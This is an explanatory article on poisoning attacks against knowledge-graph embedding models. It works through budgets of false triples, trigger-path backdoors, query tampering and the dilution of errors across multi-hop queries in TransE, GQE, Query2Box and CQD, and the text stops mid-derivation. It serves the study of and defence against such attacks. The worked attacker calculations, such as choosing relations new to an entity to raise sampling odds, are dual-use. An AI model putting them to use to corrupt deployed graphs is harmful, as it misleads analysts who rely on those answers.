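# How poisoned knowledge-graph training data leads to wrong answers to multi-hop queries in embedding models

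## Knowledge graphs, embedding models and multi-hop queries

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as triples (head entity, relation, tail entity), for example (Athens, located in, Greece). The entities are the nodes of a graph, and the relations label the arrows between them. Freebase, DBpedia and Wikidata are large general-purpose knowledge graphs, and there are specialised ones for medicine and computer security. Search engines, recommender systems and question-answering systems use these graphs. An embedding model learns a list of numbers (a vector), or a region of space, for each entity and relation, and uses these to predict facts missing from the graph. Because the model learns from triples, someone who adds false triples to its training data or deletes true ones can change its predictions, including its answers to questions that never mention the altered facts. Researchers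 call this poisoning.

A security analyst might ask how to mitigate the malware that targets BusyBox, a bundle of small Unix programs that runs on many routers, cameras and other cheap networked devices. A security knowledge graph may hold the triples (BusyBox, targeted by, Mirai) and (Mirai, mitigated by, credential reset). Mirai is malware that recruits such devices for denial-of-service attacks, and a credential reset replaces their passwords. The first triple leads from BusyBox to Mirai, and the second leads from Mirai to the answer, a credential reset. *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) builds its account of attacks around a slightly longer version of this question.

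### Predicting single links

Following triples works only where the triples exist, and many are missing from real graphs. *A Survey of Task-Oriented Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Niu, Li and Lin, 2025) reports that 75% of the people in Freebase have no recorded nationality and 60% of those in DBpedia have no recorded birthplace. If the triple that joins BusyBox to Mirai is missing, an ordinary database lookup that needs it returns nothing, even if the rest of the graph is complete.

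Link prediction is the usual way to fill in missing facts. Given (BusyBox, targeted by, ?), the model puts every entity in the blank, scores each resulting triple and ranks the candidates. This can work because the facts in a graph overlap. *Complex Embeddings for Simple Link Prediction* (Trouillon, Welbl and colleagues, 2016) gives the example that a person's city of birth determines their country of birth. Other inferences are less certain, since a person born in Athens may not have Greek nationality, so the model also has to weigh other facts about them.

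Models differ mainly in the scoring function. TransE, which Bordes and colleagues published in 2013, treats a relation as a displacement. With **h**, **r** and **t** for the vectors of head, relation and tail, its score is the distance

‖**h** + **r** − **t**‖,

and a small distance means a plausible triple. In a toy space of two dimensions, let BusyBox sit at (1, 2) and let "targeted by" be the displacement (3, −1). Their sum is (4, 1). An entity at (4, 1) fits perfectly, while one at (4, 3) is 2 units off. The scheme has an obvious weakness, which Niu, Li and Lin describe in general terms. BusyBox is also a target of BrickerBot, malware that disables devices permanently. Training then pulls Mirai and BrickerBot towards the same point (4, 1), and the model loses its means of telling them apart.

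DistMult multiplies where TransE adds. Its score is the sum over all dimensions

h₁r₁t₁ + h₂r₂t₂ + … + h_N r_N t_N,

and here a high score means a plausible triple. Swapping head and tail leaves every product unchanged, so DistMult must give (Mirai, targeted by, BusyBox) the same score as (BusyBox, targeted by, Mirai). *Knowledge Base Completion* (2017) calls this built-in assumption of symmetry clearly unrealistic, though the model performs well on standard tests all the same. Its vectors also hold more than isolated facts. In *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases* (2014), the work that introduced DistMult, the researchers extracted "if A and B, then C" rules from the learned embeddings, among them rules that chain relations together.

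ComplEx, Trouillon and colleagues' model, solves the symmetry problem by using complex numbers. The score is the real part of the sum of rᵢhᵢt̄ᵢ, where t̄ᵢ is the complex conjugate of tᵢ (tᵢ with the sign of its imaginary part flipped). In one dimension, with h = 1, r = i and t = i, the product is i · 1 · (−i) = 1. Exchanging head and tail gives i · i · 1 = −1, so the two directions get opposite scores. Trouillon and colleagues tested this on an artificial graph of 30 entities with one symmetric and one antisymmetric relation. DistMult predicted only the symmetric relation correctly, and TransE did poorly, especially on the antisymmetric one.

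To train any of these models one needs false triples as well as true ones, and a graph lists only facts that somebody took to be true. The standard device is negative sampling. The training program takes a triple from the graph, replaces one end with a random entity, giving for example (BusyBox, targeted by, credential reset), and labels the result false. Trouillon and colleagues label a true triple Y = +1 and a false one Y = −1, write φ for the model's score, and minimise the sum of

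log(1 + exp(−Yφ))

over the training triples, plus a penalty on large vector entries. A triple with the label +1 and a score of 2 costs about 0.13; with a score of −2 it costs about 2.13, and the optimiser moves the vectors to bring the cost down. Some of the "false" samples will be true facts that nobody has recorded. On the positive side the loss takes the training file at its word. A planted triple pulls on the vectors just as a genuine one does, and since every fact about an entity shares that entity's vector, the pull reaches other facts too.

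Two measures of accuracy recur in the experiments. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, and Hits@k is the share of cases in which the correct answer is among the top k. Let a model rank the correct answers to three queries at 1, 4 and 20. Then

- MRR = (1/1 + 1/4 + 1/20) / 3 = 1.30 / 3 ≈ 0.43
- Hits@3 = 1/3 ≈ 0.33
- Hits@10 = 2/3 ≈ 0.67

MRR is most sensitive to changes at the top of the list. It drops by 0.17 if an attack pushes the answer at rank 1 down to rank 2, but by less than 0.01 if the attack pushes the answer at rank 20 down to rank 40. Evaluators usually "filter" the list first by removing other answers already known to be correct, so that these do not count against the model.

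### Answering questions that need several links

The BusyBox question goes beyond link prediction because it asks for an entity two steps away. In logical notation it reads

V? such that there exists V: targeted by(BusyBox, V) and mitigated by(V, V?).

BusyBox is the anchor, the known entity from which the query starts. V is the intermediate entity, a piece of malware that the analyst does not name, and V? is the answer. *Neural Graph Reasoning*, a survey, calls this task complex logical query answering. "Multi-hop query" is the common term for a question whose answer is two or more relations away from the anchor.

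Predicting every missing link before searching would produce an enormous graph, and in the worst case the search time grows exponentially with the number of unnamed entities in the query. Researchers have found two ways to avoid these problems.

One approach is to embed the whole query. *Embedding Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs* (Hamilton, Bajaj and colleagues, 2018) presented Graph Query Embedding (GQE), which gives each relation a square matrix **R** and follows the relation by multiplying a vector by that matrix. This multiplication is GQE's projection operator. For the BusyBox question, the model multiplies the vector of BusyBox by the "targeted by" matrix, multiplies the result by the "mitigated by" matrix, and returns the entities whose vectors point in the most similar direction. The first multiplication produces a vector meant to represent all malware that targets BusyBox, so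 the name Mirai never appears in the calculation.

When two paths must lead to the same answer, as in "malware that targets BusyBox and launches denial-of-service attacks", an intersection operator merges their vectors. GQE passes each vector through a small neural network, takes the average or minimum of the outputs, and multiplies the result by another matrix. Hamilton and colleagues prove that these operations can reproduce the answers in the training graph exactly if the number of dimensions grows in proportion to the number of entities. Working systems have far fewer dimensions, so facts have to share them.

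A single point represents a set poorly. *Query2box* (Ren, Hu and Leskovec, 2020) replaces it with an axis-aligned box, which has a centre and an offset (half its width in each dimension). Entities remain points. Projection adds the relation's centre to the box's centre and the relation's offset to the box's offset. In the toy space, BusyBox starts as a box of size zero at (1, 2). If "targeted by" has the offset (1, 0.5), one projection yields a box centred on (4, 1) that runs from 3 to 5 in the first dimension and from 0.5 to 1.5 in the second. Mirai at (3.5, 1) and BrickerBot at (4.5, 1) both fit inside without coinciding, which is impossible in TransE. If "mitigated by" has the centre (0, 4) and the offset (0.5, 0.5), the final box has the centre (4, 5) and the offset (1.5, 1). Offsets are never negative, so a box can shrink only at an intersection, not along a chain of projections.

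The model ranks entities by their distance outside the box plus α times their distance inside it, with α between 0 and 1, so that anything within the box counts as close. Training applies negative sampling to whole queries, aiming to place correct answers within a margin γ of the box and random non-answers beyond that margin. Because the training queries are drawn from the graph itself, one false triple can enter the training set many times, once for each sampled query whose path includes it.

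BetaE, by Ren and Leskovec, replaces boxes with Beta distributions, which are probability curves on the interval from 0 to 1. According to *Logic Embeddings for Complex Query Answering* (Luus, Sen and colleagues, 2021), BetaE was the first query embedding that could handle "not", which it does by inverting the density; boxes can't represent "not" because the region outside a box is not a box. BetaE merges two paths by a weighted interpolation of their distributions.

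Learned operators of this kind only approximate logic. In *Fuzzy Logic Based Logical Query Answering on Knowledge Graphs*, Chen, Hu and Sun (2022) show that when a model computes intersection as a plain average, an entity halfway between two query vectors scores higher for "A and B" than for "A" alone, which no sound logic allows. Query2Box passes their test for this error, but GQE and BetaE fail it.

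The other approach keeps track of the intermediate entities. *Complex Query Answering with Neural Link Predictors* (Arakelyan, Daza and colleagues, 2020) presents Continuous Query Decomposition (CQD), which needs only an ordinary link predictor with scores scaled from 0 to 1. The paper uses ComplEx. For the BusyBox question, CQD scores every entity as the missing end of (BusyBox, targeted by, ?) and keeps the best k. For each of these, it scores every entity as the missing end of the "mitigated by" triple and again keeps the best k, which leaves at most k² candidate answers. A t-norm, a function that generalises "and" to degrees of truth, then combines the two link scores.

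The choice of t-norm can change the answer. In an invented example, the link predictor gives Mirai 0.9 as the malware and credential reset 0.6 as its mitigation, and it gives BrickerBot 0.7 and firmware reinstallation 0.7. The product t-norm ranks credential reset first, 0.54 to 0.49, while the minimum t-norm ranks firmware reinstallation first, 0.7 to 0.6. With either t-norm, the analyst can see which malware led to the answer. Arakelyan and colleagues also tried a continuous variant that searches for the best vector for V, whether or not any real entity has that vector, so it doesn't identify an intermediate entity.

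CQD trains only on single links, yet it beat query-embedding models by a relative 8% to 40% on Hits@3. Those models need far more data. Arakelyan and colleagues count roughly 1.2 million training queries for Query2Box on FB15k-237, a standard test graph taken from Freebase. Chen and colleagues object that CQD is slow on graphs with millions of entities, because it has to score every entity for every link in the query, and that its accuracy can be no better than the link predictor's. This dependence makes the effects of poisoning easier to study, because false triples that corrupt a link predictor directly corrupt the CQD answers that use its scores. Query-embedding models learn their operators from whole queries, so researchers have to test them separately.

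Some later systems combine elements of the two approaches. *Answering Complex Logical Queries on Knowledge Graphs via Query Computation Tree Optimization* (2022) describes one, GNN-QE, which trains a neural network to follow relations but works on fuzzy sets, in which each entity has an explicit degree of membership. According to the same paper, a drawback of the older embeddings is that they have no mapping back to a definite set of entities.

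Researchers label query shapes with a short code in which "p" stands for a projection and "i" for an intersection. Luus and colleagues list the seven shapes that use neither "or" nor "not". The examples here extend the BusyBox question.

| Shape | Structure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1p | one hop | Which malware targets BusyBox? |
| 2p | two hops | What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox? |
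| 3p | three hops | Who supplies what mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox? |
| 2i | two paths meet at the answer | Which malware targets BusyBox and launches denial-of-service attacks? |
| 3i | three paths meet at the answer | The same, and also spreads through open Telnet ports? |
| pi | a two-hop and a one-hop path meet at the answer | What mitigates malware that targets BusyBox and is also a measure that a given vendor supports? |
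| ip | two paths meet at the intermediate entity, then one more hop | What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox and launches denial-of-service attacks? |

Evaluators of multi-hop queries separate easy answers, which can be reached by following links in the training graph, from hard answers, which require at least one predicted link. *Adapting Neural Link Predictors for Data-Efficient Complex Query Answering* (2023) follows the usual protocol and computes MRR over the hard answers, ranking each against entities that do not answer the query. But hard answers often require only one predicted link. *CQD-SHAP* (2025) reports an earlier finding that 98.1% of the two-hop query-answer pairs in a widely used benchmark require predicting only one link, because the training graph already contains the other. The other 1.9% require predicting both. Newer versions of the test sets, FB15k-237+H and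 NELL995+H, contain 10,000 pairs of each kind. An attack that lowers two-hop accuracy on the older benchmarks may therefore have impaired the prediction of one link without affecting how the model chains links.

The search approach is prominent in the 2025 literature. *CQD-SHAP* explains CQD's answers using Shapley values, which divide credit among contributors. *Efficient and Scalable Neural Symbolic Search for Knowledge Graph Complex Query Answering* (2025) aims to make search practical for large graphs. A thesis, *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025), includes an adapted version of CQD. The original cannot handle "not", and its link scores are not calibrated to be combined, so the adapted version trains a small extra component to adjust the scores. Some 2025 papers, including *Counting Still Counts*, still cite Query2Box, although a citation is weak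 evidence that anyone deploys the model. The age of the models matters here because Xi and colleagues attacked systems from the query-embedding family, which uses learned projection and intersection operators.

### What an attacker can change

Poisoning means adding or deleting training triples so that the trained model makes errors. The attacker's budget is the number of triples they may add or delete. Xi and colleagues write it as |G⁺| ≤ n_g, where G⁺ is the set of added facts, and impose it to keep the attack inconspicuous. A budget is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the graph and the degree of the entities involved (the number of triples each appears in). Ten false triples are a tiny fraction of a graph of several million, but they can outnumber the existing triples about an obscure piece of malware.

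Attacks differ in their goals. In a degrading attack, the attacker wants the model to stop giving the correct answer for selected links or queries and does not care which wrong answer replaces it. For example, the analyst who asks about BusyBox no longer sees credential reset at the top of the list. Researchers measure such an attack by the fall in MRR or Hits@k on the selected queries.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker chooses which wrong answer the model should give. Xi and colleagues define the attack by a trigger pattern, made up of an anchor and a path of relations, and a target answer that every query containing the pattern should return. In their example, the trigger is the path from BusyBox through "targeted by" and "mitigated by", and the target answer is credential reset. That advice is sound for Mirai but useless for BrickerBot, so an analyst who follows it when dealing with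 BrickerBot leaves the devices exposed. For this attack, Hits@k measures how often the target answer ranks in the top k, so a high value means the attack succeeded. Both degrading and backdoor attacks also aim to leave answers to all other queries unchanged, since a model that fails everywhere is likely to be inspected.

An untargeted attack lowers accuracy over the whole graph rather than aiming at a particular fact or query. The terms vary between papers, and sometimes within a single paper. Xi and colleagues call a degrading attack "targeted" in their taxonomy but refer to "targeted and untargeted" attacks in their introduction.

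How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. Some experiments assume full access to the graph and the model. Xi and colleagues instead assume an attacker who has a surrogate graph (a partial copy of the victim's graph, such as one assembled from public sources) and knows the general type of embedding. The attacker does not know the victim's training queries, the questions users will ask, or the model's exact design. The attacker trains a model on the surrogate graph and uses it to plan the false triples, hoping they will also work on the real system.

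Xi and colleagues also study an attack that tampers with the query and leaves the graph untouched. Analysts write queries from the evidence they have, and an attacker can add to that evidence. For example, BrickerBot's author might make it launch ordinary denial-of-service attacks as well as destroying devices. The analyst includes the extra symptom in the query, and a sound model trained on correct data then answers a misleading question. Screening triples before training does not prevent this. Xi and colleagues also test false triples and misleading evidence together, but the success rate of the combined attack alone does not show how much of the harm came from the triples.

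## Theory: how one false triple can change the answer to a chained query

A false triple can affect the answer to a multi-hop query in three ways. It can shift the vectors from which the model computes the answer. It can change the score of a link used in the search for an answer. If the model trains on whole queries, the triple can also add false question-and-answer pairs to the training set. The calculations below illustrate these effects with invented scores and distances, and they simplify training so that the sums can be done by hand.

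### Shifted embeddings

TransE gives the simplest algebra. Suppose that training minimises the squared distance, uses no negative samples, and holds every vector fixed except that of one entity, **e**. Each triple about the entity then implies a position for it: (h, r, e) implies **h** + **r**, and (e, r, t) implies **t** − **r**. If the entity has d triples, which imply the positions **p**₁ to **p**_d, the loss is

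‖**e** − **p**₁‖² + ‖**e** − **p**₂‖² + … + ‖**e** − **p**_d‖²,

and it is smallest when **e** is the mean of those positions. A false triple that implies the position **q** changes the mean to (d**e** + **q**)/(d + 1). The entity therefore moves by

(**q** − **e**)/(d + 1),

which is its distance from the false position divided by its degree plus one.

Let BusyBox have 9 genuine triples, and let an attacker add a false one that implies a position 10 units away. BusyBox moves by 10/10 = 1 unit. The false triple could concern anything, for example the programming language in which BusyBox is written. But TransE can answer "What mitigates the malware that targets BusyBox?" by ranking entities by their distance from the query point

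BusyBox + "targeted by" + "mitigated by",

and this point moves by the same 1 unit. Every other query that starts from BusyBox also shifts by 1 unit.

The error then spreads to neighbouring entities. When BusyBox moves by 1 unit, the position it implies for Mirai also moves by 1 unit. If Mirai has 20 triples, that position is one of 20 in the mean, so the mean moves by 1/20 = 0.05. If credential reset, the next hop, has 5 triples, it moves by 0.05/5 = 0.01. Each hop divides the shift by the degree of the entity that receives it.

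The shift shrinks quickly with distance, but the number of affected entities grows. In a graph where every entity has 10 neighbours and no two share any others, a 1-unit shift in one entity moves its 10 neighbours by 0.1 each and 90 further entities by 0.01 each. The total movement hardly falls, from 1 unit to 0.9, but few rankings are close enough for a shift of 0.01 to reverse them. Xi and colleagues make a similar assumption when they plan an attack, optimising only the vectors near the anchor and treating those of distant entities as fixed.

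Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Knowledge Graph Embedding*, use the same simplification. They consider only the facts about one entity, ignore the negative samples and hold the other vectors fixed. They conclude that an entity with more neighbours moves less when one of them shifts. They use this rule to choose paths for an indirect attack, which edits facts about entities that are not in the target.

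Holding everything else fixed ignores feedback, because Mirai's movement also shifts one of the positions implied for BusyBox. If b is BusyBox's shift and m is Mirai's, the numbers above give b = 1 + m/10 and m = b/20, so b ≈ 1.005 and m ≈ 0.0503. The feedback increases both shifts by about half a per cent. It would be larger between two entities with few triples each. *Feature Propagation on Knowledge Graphs using Cellular Sheaves* (2023) solves the general problem, in which many vectors adjust to one another at once, for a family of models that includes TransE. The method is meant to extend an embedding from one part of a graph to the rest, and the paper gives both a closed-form solution and an iterative scheme that converges to it. The classical method behind it, harmonic extension, sets each unknown value to the weighted mean of the neighbouring values.

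An attacker may prefer to move a wrong answer towards the query. Let the true answer, credential reset, lie 0.9 units from the query point, and let a wrong one, "browser update", lie 3 units away. The attacker adds triples such as (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update), each of which implies the query point as the position of browser update. If browser update has n genuine facts and the attacker adds m false ones, its distance from the query point becomes

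3n/(n + m).

To rank first, it must come closer than 0.9, which requires m > 7n/3. The attacker needs 5 false triples against 2 genuine facts (distance 0.86) and 47 against 20 (distance 0.896). In both cases, more than 70% of the graph's triples about browser update must be false.

An attacker can succeed with fewer triples than these budgets. Under a squared loss, a more distant position pulls harder, so the attacker does better with triples that imply a point on the far side of the query point. If they imply a point 3 units beyond it, the distance becomes 3|n − m|/(n + m).

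| Genuine facts about the wrong answer | False triples needed, aimed at the query point | False triples needed, aimed 3 units beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 3 |
| 20 | 47 | 11 |
| 100 | 234 | 54 |

In either column, the number of false triples needed grows in proportion to the degree of the wrong answer, so promoting an obscure entity takes far fewer than promoting a well-documented one. A graph holds each triple only once, which limits the attacker in practice. Forty-seven false triples with the relation "mitigated by" need 47 different heads, and not all of these will imply exactly the position the attacker wants.

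A false triple usually moves a relation's vector much less than an entity's, because a relation usually appears in many more triples. Under the same assumptions, a relation's vector is the mean of **t** − **h** over all the triples that carry it. If "mitigated by" labels 999 genuine triples, a false one that implies a displacement 10 units off moves its vector by 10/1,000 = 0.01, a hundredth of the shift of BusyBox. The imbalance can be even larger in real graphs. The cyber-threat graph that Xi and colleagues attacked has 178,000 entities, 23 relation types and 996,000 facts, so an average entity takes part in about 11 triples and an average relation labels about 43,000. Zhang and colleagues aim their attacks at entities because of a similar imbalance in Freebase, which has over 30 million entities and 1,345 relation types. But some relations are rare, and the same false triple would move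 the vector of a relation with only 4 genuine triples by 2 units.

A small shift in a relation vector affects every query that uses the relation, whatever its anchor. If a path uses the relation k times, the shift is added k times. *Traversing Knowledge Graphs in Vector Space* (Guu, Miller and Liang, 2015) gives "type of / type of / type of" as a natural query about a word. In that query, an error of 0.01 in the relation vector would become 0.03 at the query point. If a path follows a relation forwards and then backwards, and the model represents the backward step as exactly −**r**, the two errors cancel. Guu and colleagues start the backward vector at −**r** but then train it separately, so in their model the errors may not cancel exactly.

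### Errors in query evaluation

Most query-embedding models do more than add vectors, so an error at an early hop can grow or shrink before it reaches the answer. Let the clean model apply the operators f₁ to f_k in turn. Let poisoning change the output of the i-th operator by at most εᵢ for any given input. Each clean operator also has a Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. After hop i, the error is at most the new error εᵢ plus Lᵢ times the error that came in. Applying this rule from the anchor to the answer gives

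total error ≤ ε₁L₂L₃…L_k + ε₂L₃…L_k + … + ε_k.

Each hop's error counts once, multiplied by the Lipschitz constants of the operators after it. A shift in the anchor adds one more term, multiplied by all k constants.

If each of three hops has an error of 0.1, the bound for TransE is 0.3, because TransE only translates and every constant is therefore 1. With operators that can double distances, the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, and more than half comes from the first hop. With operators that halve distances, the bound is 0.175. In GQE, the constant is the largest stretch that the relation's matrix produces in any direction. But a large constant in GQE does not necessarily mean a large error in the ranking, because Hamilton and colleagues score entities by angle, and a matrix that doubles every vector leaves all angles unchanged.

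The bound also shows when an answer is safe. If only the query point moves, the order of two entities can't change until the point has moved by at least half the difference between their distances. With the true answer at 0.9 and the wrong one at 3, that is (3 − 0.9)/2 = 1.05 units, so the 1-unit shift of BusyBox would be slightly too small to change the order, even in the worst direction. The bound gives only the worst case, since errors at different hops can point in opposite directions and cancel.

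Models trained on clean data already make errors of this kind. Guu and colleagues trained models on single links, using a loss that stops pulling the correct entity closer once it leads the wrong ones by a fixed margin. They argue that the remaining discrepancy adds noise at each step of a path. They then tested the models on paths of two or more hops made up entirely of links from the training set. On Freebase, a bilinear model (one matrix per relation, as in GQE) ranked the correct answer above only 49.3% of the wrong ones, about the same as guessing. Training on paths raised this to 82.1%. On WordNet, a graph of word meanings, the same model scored 96.9% without path training, so the size of the problem depends heavily on the graph. It also depends on the model, since TransE scored 85.3% on Freebase with single-link training and 87.5% with path training.

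Ordinary error of this kind reduces the shift that poisoning must cause to change the answer. Suppose each hop adds 0.45 units of error in the same direction. The true answer is then 0.9 units from the query point after two hops and 1.35 after three. If the wrong answer stays 3 units from the query point, the shift needed to make it the closer of the two falls from 1.05 units to 0.825. Extra hops between a poisoned entity and the rest of the query have the opposite effect because they dilute the shift caused by poisoning. Xi and colleagues measured effects of path length in both directions.

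CQD has no projection operators to distort, so its errors enter through the link scores. Let the link predictor give 0.9 to (BusyBox, targeted by, Mirai) and 0.8 to (Mirai, mitigated by, credential reset). The product t-norm gives the true path 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Before the attack, (Mirai, mitigated by, browser update) scores 0.10, and the path through it scores 0.09. The attacker adds this one triple to the training data, and suppose its score rises to 0.85. Now the false path scores

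0.9 × 0.85 = 0.765,

which beats 0.72. The analyst asked about BusyBox, and no triple about BusyBox has changed.

Choosing a different t-norm would not reverse this ranking. The minimum gives 0.85 against 0.80, and the Łukasiewicz t-norm, max(a + b − 1, 0), gives 0.75 against 0.70. *Rethinking Complex Queries on Knowledge Graphs with Neural Link Predictors* (2023) lists monotonicity as one of the t-norm axioms, which means that raising one input never lowers the result. Both paths begin with the same link, so the path with the higher-scoring second link can't score lower overall under any t-norm.

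The same axioms also limit the attacker. Neutrality requires that combining a with 1 gives back a, and together with monotonicity this means that no path can score higher than its lowest-scoring link. Suppose the false triple is about another piece of malware, and the predictor gives a score of only 0.7 to the link between that malware and its target, BusyBox. Even if the second link scores 1, the path scores only 0.7, which is less than the competing score of 0.72. The attacker must either find an intermediate entity that already has a strong first link or add triples for both links.

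CQD scores a candidate by its best path, so one false path can change the answer. If ten pieces of malware each led to credential reset with a score of 0.72, credential reset would still score 0.72, and browser update would still win with 0.765. Evidence is pooled when an entity's position is the mean of many implied positions, but CQD doesn't pool the ten genuine paths. A method that counted paths would favour the true answer. In a case Guu and colleagues describe, each entity has its own dimension and each relation's matrix records exactly which entities it joins, so the bilinear score equals the number of distinct paths. Credential reset would then score 10 and browser update 1.

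In CQD, beam search keeps only the k highest-scoring intermediate entities, so false triples can remove an answer without promoting any particular replacement. Suppose k = 4 and Mirai ranks third among the malware thought to target BusyBox. If two false triples raise two other programs above Mirai, it falls to fifth place and the search drops it. The path through Mirai, which scored 0.72, is lost even though the scores of both its links are unchanged. Credential reset then falls to the score of its best remaining path, if it has one. The two other programs don't have to be connected to any wrong answer, and any margin over Mirai is enough.

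A wider beam makes this harder. Arakelyan and colleagues chose k from the powers of two between 4 and 256, based on accuracy on held-out queries. With k = 256, the attacker would need to lift 254 programs above Mirai. Wider beams have drawbacks in some systems. *Variational Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (2018) presents a model that finds paths between two entities and infers their relation from those paths. Small beams missed paths that joined genuine pairs, large beams included noisy ones, and a beam of 5 gave the best balance. In CQD, the extra intermediate entities do less harm because their first-link scores are low, and no path through them can score higher than its first link.

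A corrupted first hop does not always produce a wrong answer. Arakelyan and colleagues asked CQD which international organisations include the country of nationality of Thomas Aquinas. The correct answers, including NATO and the European Union, took the first four places, but CQD had reached them through the wrong country. Many countries belong to the same organisations, so the error did not affect the final ranking. When different intermediate entities share answers, an attack on the first hop may have little effect, and a test of only the final answers will miss the corruption.

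### Corrupted training queries

How often a false triple can enter the training queries of a model such as GQE depends on how many paths run through it. Suppose its head has 20 incoming edges and its tail has 30 outgoing ones. The false edge is then the second hop of 20 two-hop paths and the first hop of 30 more, 50 in all. It is also the middle hop of 20 × 30 = 600 three-hop paths, and the first or last hop of others, whose number depends on how many edges the neighbours have.

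These queries mostly change vectors other than those of the two entities in the false triple. When a TransE-style model trains on a three-hop path, the loss contains the anchor, the three relations and the answer, but not the intermediate entities. For the 600 paths with the false edge in the middle, training therefore adjusts up to 20 anchors, up to 30 answers and the relation vectors that connect them, which other queries also use. Inspecting only the head and tail of the false triple would miss this part of the damage.

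Query sampling also keeps training from correcting the false answers. For each training query, Hamilton and colleagues draw a positive example at random from the answers in the training graph and a negative example from the entities outside that set. Once a false edge makes browser update reachable, it can be drawn as a positive example for that query but no longer as a negative one. If the query has 4 genuine answers, browser update is the positive example a fifth of the time. Conversely, if deleting an edge removes the only path to a true answer, that answer can be drawn as a negative example, so training may push it away from the query.

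The sampling determines how many of the possible paths enter the training set. Guu and colleagues turned 316,232 Freebase triples into 6,266,058 training queries, including the original triples. The added queries are paths of at least two hops, so together they traverse the average edge at least 37 times. Arakelyan and colleagues report similar growth in the data that GQE and Query2Box use for FB15k, an older and larger version of FB15k-237. Adding longer chains and intersections increases the training set from about 960,000 single-link examples to 65 million examples.

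On a very large graph, a fixed number of samples may miss the false edge altogether. Hamilton and colleagues sampled a million two-edge queries and a million three-edge queries from a biomedical graph with over 8 million edges, after removing 10% of the edges for testing. The queries contain 5 million edges in total, fewer than 0.7 per remaining edge, so many edges, true or false, would not have appeared in any multi-hop training query. The 650 paths in the example are therefore those the program could sample, and it may train on far fewer.

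Some edges are more likely to enter the sample than others. The random walks of Guu and colleagues first choose a relation type, with equal chances for every type found at the current entity, and then choose one of the entities that the relation leads to. Suppose an entity has 20 edges for each of three relation types. About 1.6% of the walks leaving the entity (1/3 × 1/21) would follow an added false edge with one of these relations, compared with 25% if the false edge had a fourth relation, new to that entity. An attacker who knew the sampling method could therefore choose a new relation, though it may also look more suspicious.

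Defenders can avoid this form of damage by training on single links only, as CQD does, but this would make query-embedding models less accurate. Hamilton and colleagues report that training on whole queries improved their accuracy measure by an average of 13.3% on the biomedical graph and 13.9% on a graph of Reddit activity. Training on whole queries thus reduces ordinary errors along a path, but it also lets a false edge affect training in more places.

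### Queries with several paths

A false answer is harder to plant in an intersection query because all the paths have to agree on it. In TransE, if two one-hop paths lead to the same answer, the point with the smallest total squared distance to the positions they predict is halfway between those positions. An error δ in one predicted position moves this point by δ/2, or by δ/k if there are k such paths.

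A path of k hops has 1/k of the weight of a single hop. In a two-hop path, the loss is smallest when the intermediate entity is halfway between the position predicted from the anchor and the one implied by the answer. Substituting this position into the loss leaves half the squared distance between the answer and the end of the path. In a pi query, where a two-hop path and a one-hop path meet at the answer, the best point is therefore one third of the two-hop prediction plus two thirds of the one-hop prediction. An error of size δ moves this point by δ/3 if it is in the two-hop path and by 2δ/3 if it is in the one-hop path. A short poisoned path therefore has more influence when the genuine paths beside it are long. Xi and colleagues explain their results similarly, describing long paths as weaker constraints.

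*Knowledge Sheaves* (2021) answers queries by this kind of balancing and compares it with simply summing the vectors. On two-way intersections in NELL-995, a graph extracted from web pages, the two methods scored almost equally on easy answers, with an MRR of 0.280 for balancing and 0.281 for summing. Balancing did better on pi queries (0.340 versus 0.271) and on ip queries, in which two paths meet at the intermediate entity (0.296 versus 0.104). These results support the balancing model as a description of how such queries work, but the tests used clean data, so they don't measure its resistance to false triples.

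Averaging only reduces an error, so a large enough δ can still move the result to a wrong answer. A t-norm is stricter because the combined score can't exceed the score on either branch. Suppose the poisoned branch of a 2i query gives browser update a score of 0.95 and the clean branch gives it 0.10. The product is 0.095, far below the 0.64 of a true answer that scores 0.8 on each branch. Even a score of 1 on the poisoned branch would only raise the product to 0.10, so the attacker has to corrupt both branches. In the analysis by Chen and colleagues, Query2Box respects the same limit but GQE and BetaE do not, so intersections should protect GQE and BetaE less.

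This protection works against attacks that plant a false answer, but not against those that push the true answer down the ranking. Under a t-norm, a low score on either branch gives the true answer a low combined score. If the true answer scores 0.8 on both branches, the product is 0.64. A false triple that lowers one of those scores to 0.1 reduces the product to 0.08, and a wrong answer that scores 0.3 on both branches then ranks higher, with 0.09. A degrading attack needs to damage only one branch, so each extra branch gives the attacker another possible target.

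Training on intersections both helps and hinders the attacker. A false edge pairs with every other edge that points to its tail. If the tail has 10 genuine incoming edges, the graph contains 10 corrupted two-way intersections and 45 corrupted three-way ones, all with the tail as a false answer. But Hamilton and colleagues also train on hard negatives, which are entities that satisfy at least one branch of an intersection but not all of them. An entity that satisfies only the poisoned branch is a hard negative, so training pushes it away from the query.

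### Negative samples, joint training and nonlinear operators

Real training differs from the hand calculations in ways that change the numbers and sometimes the conclusions. One difference is the loss. With a squared distance, a false triple pulls harder the further it is from the existing vectors, which is why the attacker needed so many fewer triples when aiming beyond the query point. The logistic loss of Trouillon and colleagues has a limited slope, so a positive triple never pulls on its score with a strength above 1, however low the score. The strength is 0.88 at a score of −2 and 0.12 at a score of 2. Extreme false triples therefore gain less under this loss, and well-fitted genuine triples resist less than the mean would suggest until something begins to displace them.

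Without negative samples, the simplified loss has a trivial minimum in which every entity sits at the same point and every relation is zero. The example avoids this by holding the other vectors fixed. In a real model, each negative sample pushes an entity away from a query it doesn't answer, so an entity's final position depends on these pushes as well as the pulls of its facts. Guu and colleagues drew 10 negative samples for each training query. They also confined the entity vectors to a ball of radius 1, so no two entities could be more than 2 units apart. The formula for the mean includes neither the negative samples nor this limit.

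Joint training changes who gives way. The calculation for browser update held the heads of the false triples fixed, but both ends of a triple can move. Let the head have a genuine facts and the tail b, and let a false triple open a gap of size g between the position it implies for the tail and the tail's actual position. If both entities are free to move and all others are fixed, the gap that remains after training is

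g/(1 + 1/a + 1/b),

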